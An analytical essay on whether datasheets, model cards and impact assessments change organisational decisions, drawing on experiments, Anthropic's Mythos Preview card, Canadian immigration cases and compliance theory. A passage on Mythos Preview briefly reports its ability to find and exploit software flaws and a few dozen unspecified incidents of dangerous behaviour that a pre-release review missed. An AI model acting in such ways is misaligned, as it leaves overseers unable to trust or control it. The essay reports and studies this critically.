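Gebru and colleagues hoped that filling in a datasheet would make a dataset's creators think. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether reading one has the same effect on other engineers. She gave 23 machine learning workers and students an invented job for a jewellery chain that wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras and later recognise repeat thieves and suspicious behaviour. The 171 training photos mostly showed white people and men.

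Boyd also gave 11 randomly chosen participants a datasheet. It disclosed that the photos came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people in them might not have consented. Participants worked for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud, and Boyd then interviewed them.

Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. With samples this small, a gap at least this large in favour of datasheets would occur by chance about 15% of the time even if datasheets made no difference. The recordings give some further support, since four participants raised their first concern while reading the datasheet. Another read all of it and jokingly dismissed several answers with "don't care", but said "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable" after reading that nobody had analysed the effects on the people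 in the photos.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether datasheets change what people do. All four participants who considered replacing the dataset had the datasheet, but the only one who considered stopping the project did not. No participant had a real client or deadline. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, which may have made both groups unusually alert to racial bias.

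All 12 people without a datasheet raised a problem once Boyd interviewed them, though five did so only when she asked directly about ethical or legal issues. Asking engineers might therefore achieve much of what a datasheet does. Boyd suggests asking at irregular intervals, because people might get used to answering "no" if asked at every meeting.

Studies of people who write the documents are less encouraging. Winecoff and Bogen describe practitioners who copied text from documents about other systems, left questions blank or, misunderstanding how bias could arise, wrote that it was irrelevant. Some felt unqualified to predict harms. Many thought documentation mattered less for promotion than building products, and organisations rarely made it a priority unless a regulation or a client required it.

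An author who notices a problem may be unable to fix it. In one workplace study that Winecoff and Bogen cite, data labellers understood that racial identity was complicated, but the company still used fixed, mutually exclusive categories because of business demands. By contrast, a study of Wikipedia communities found that people made better-informed design decisions when they discussed their values and wrote the documentation together, though the discussion may have mattered more than the document.

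### The download experiment

In October 2022, about 43% of the models on Hugging Face had a card, and those models received 90.5% of all downloads. Developers may write better cards for popular models, so these figures do not show that cards attract users. To test whether they do, Liang, Rajani and colleagues added cards themselves in *What's documented in AI?* (2024).

The researchers picked 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model. On average, the cards were about 600 words long and took 40 minutes to write. The researchers added the cards in two batches and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. They also tracked 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

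| Batch | Models given a card | Change in their downloads (95% confidence interval) | Change for the comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 7 November 2022 | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to +5.9%) | +2.4% |
| Week of 14 November 2022 | 16 | +29.0% (+10.6% to +47.5%) | No significant change |

The larger batch showed no effect, and the smaller one showed a large but very uncertain effect. The average rise across all 42 models is about 12%, but that figure describes neither batch well. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. This explanation is weak because the comparison models went through the same holiday, and Thanksgiving also fell within the three weeks after the later cards went up. The researchers call for larger studies.

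Even a reliable rise in downloads would not show that people were using the models more safely. Clear installation instructions could attract users without informing them about risks, and a good warning could reduce downloads. If a recruitment firm reads that a model performs badly on older people's applications and decides not to use it, the card has served its purpose, but in the experiment this would count as a lost download. A better study would give engineers a task for which one model is unsuitable, vary the cards and record which model they choose.

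Studies suggest that people mostly consult documentation when they have a question. According to Winecoff and Bogen, many practitioners skim a document and then ask for a meeting, and product designers often prefer to talk to the data scientists. In Boyd's experiment, 10 of the 11 people with a datasheet opened it. Three remarked on its length and closed it, but came back when they had a question about the data.

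A short card can be enough for a colleague who can ask its author for more details. It is less useful to a firm that downloads a model from a developer it can't contact, or to a purchasing officer who doesn't know what to ask.

### The decision to withhold Mythos Preview

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview looks like a strong example of a document affecting a release, because the company published it in April 2026 while withholding the model from the public. Anthropic explains in the card that the model could, by itself, find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Attackers could use the same skill, so Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners for defensive work.

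The card reported and justified this decision, but the test results probably caused it, and Anthropic would have had those results without writing a card. Anthropic may have found the results harder to ignore because it knew it would publish them, but outsiders cannot test that.

The decision to withhold the model did not stem from the requirements of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy either, according to a footnote in the card. The policy is the company's set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. In a forum discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, one reading of the footnote was that the policy had failed to control the release. A commenter replied that it might only mean that the danger was of another kind. Both readings can be right. The card's assessment under the policy covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not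 cyberattacks. Anthropic's leaders were more cautious than their policy required, so the policy did not oblige them to stay cautious.

Nine weeks later, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic said it had always hoped to release such a model widely once its safeguards were strong enough, and that they now were. Readers could see from the reasons published in April that the company had followed the same argument. But they could not check whether the safeguards were strong enough, because Anthropic's wording did not set a measurable standard.

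The US government issued an export control directive the following week suspending access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5* notes. No documentation rule gives a card comparable power over a release. By September, the public could use the next version of Fable, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

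An internal review of Mythos Preview in February had more direct influence than the public card. For the first time, Anthropic barred a new model from tools that would let it act on the company's systems until staff had spent 24 hours testing it for dangerous behaviour. They ran about a dozen sets of tests and wrote a single recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block.

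The review ended with a recommendation to go ahead, but it missed the worst problems. Staff later recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model. Anthropic concluded that the one-day limit had drawn attention to the most obvious failures and that the tests had not covered enough long work sessions. It changed the model's training several times with such behaviour in mind. The review could have stopped the model but lacked the evidence to justify doing so. Much better evidence appeared in the card, which was written six weeks later and had no power to stop the model.

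### Immigration cases and public pressure

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort applications and help officers process them. Rejected applicants can ask the Federal Court to review a decision, so immigration is a good area to study whether published impact assessments help the people affected.

Lawyers use the assessments. The Canadian Bar Association cites one in a paper that also discusses the Auditor General's recommendation that the immigration department review differences in processing times caused by its automation tools. But the published documents leave out some information. Prehar, in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, reproduces an assessment chart on sorting applications by risk that a lawyer had to obtain through an access to information request. In February 2026, nearly six years after departments had to start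 publishing assessments, immigration lawyers founded AIMICI to monitor the department's tools. Mach (2026), in *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools*, reports that they wanted to make it clearer how those tools work.

The assessments have made little difference in court. Several cases concern Chinook, software that helps officers process applications. In the leading case, *Haghshenas* (2023), the Federal Court rejected the argument that using Chinook made a work permit refusal unfair in itself. Law360 Canada explains that the court reviews the legality of the decision, not the software behind it. In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), the court found that speculation about the use of AI was not enough. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* says that an applicant who claims an official handed a decision over to a machine may have to show how the official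 used the AI, what data it relied on and how much it influenced the result.

An impact assessment can reveal that a tool exists and how it works, but not how it affected a particular decision. If one discloses that a tool sorts applicants into risk groups partly by their travel history, a lawyer knows what records to request. She does not know whether the tool put her client in a high-risk group, or whether that influenced the officer's decision.

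The records that could answer these questions are hard to get. In *Mehrara*, also from 2024, the applicants wanted the officer's working notes from Chinook, the risk indicators and the underlying spreadsheet. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the judge decided that the court did not need them, because a mismatch between the applicants' evidence and the officer's reasons settled the case. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* reports that the court did warn that systematically deleting such material might not be best practice, especially where there were risk indicators. *Fair process* (2025), a thesis on these tools, argues that the tools change how officials decide in ways that affect what judicial review can achieve. A saved record of what the tool did in her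 case would probably be more useful to a rejected applicant than a longer assessment of the tool.

The evidence for public pressure is stronger, though the most persuasive study concerns test results that outsiders published. In 2019, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the face analysis systems of three companies named in an earlier study by Buolamwini. All three had released new versions that made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women. Two companies not named in the earlier study had error rates above 20% for that group. General technical progress would have helped all five, so publicity probably made some of the difference. A company that publishes its own bad results may face similar pressure, but it can choose not to publish them.

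### Symbolic compliance

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal structures partly to look legitimate, which may explain why documents change decisions so little. A school or hospital may have the plans, offices and reports that outsiders expect while its staff work much as before. This separation lets the organisation gain approval without disrupting its work.

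Lauren Edelman applied a similar idea to American employment law. Because civil rights laws did not define compliance, employers created equal opportunity offices and complaint procedures. Judges increasingly accepted these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers helped define what the law required. Ari Waldman later described the same process in privacy law. He found that companies treated privacy assessments as checklists, which compliance staff ran separately from the engineers who designed the products.

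Some of the evidence on AI documents fits this theory well. An engineer who copies answers from another system's documentation has completed the document without thinking through the questions. The company that kept its racial categories let staff reflect on them but did not let this affect the data. Some US agencies relabelled risky uses of AI when the April 2026 deadline for safeguards arrived. Others retired theirs, which is a real change if the deadline was the reason.

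Mythos Preview fits Meyer and Rowan's theory less well. Anthropic gave up sales to the general public, at least for a time, and described its own failed review in the card. Its practice was stricter than its written policy, the opposite of what Meyer and Rowan would expect. The Canadian rulings do not follow Edelman's pattern either, because the judges did not treat an impact assessment as proof that a decision was fair. They focused on the officer's decision and paid little attention to the software.

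The theory is also easy to overuse, because a critic can call any document symbolic if nothing visibly changes and dismiss a visible change as public relations. A fairer test is to identify in advance a decision the document ought to affect, such as whether to release a model with a 30% error rate for one group, and then see what the organisation decides.

### How a routine can gain force

Defenders of documentation reply that a requirement can begin as a formality and become more effective once an organisation hires people to meet it and can lose money or time if it does the work badly. Their best example is the US environmental impact statement. Courts decided early that they could stop a project until the agency had studied its effects properly. Agencies hired biologists and other specialists to write the statements. Serge Taylor, a political scientist who studied the Forest Service and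 the Army Corps of Engineers in the 1980s, found that these specialists could win changes to projects partly because outside groups might sue over a weak statement.

The US National Environmental Policy Act does not require an agency to choose the least harmful project, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1989, so an agency can describe serious damage accurately and still go ahead. Fear of lawsuits also encourages agencies to write very long impact statements. In 2025, the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies' environmental studies, which weakens the threat of lawsuits that gave the agencies' environmental specialists their influence.

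Privacy assessments offer a closer comparison, because two US departments had to carry them out under the same law. In 2008, Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan compared how the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assessed plans to put radio chips in travel documents. DHS examined the privacy risks much more seriously. Bamberger and Mulligan attributed this largely to its privacy office, which had its own expert staff, a degree of independence and a chief whose position Congress had created. Two departments are a small sample, and they differed in other ways, but the legal requirement alone did not guarantee a serious assessment.

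The effect of hiring staff depends on whether they can delay a product and whether managers have a reason to listen to them. The companies Waldman studied had privacy staff too, so hiring alone is not enough. At Norvale, the engineer who finds the 30% error rate would need the authority to delay the release, or a manager who expects a customer, regulator or court to read the card and ask why the company went ahead.
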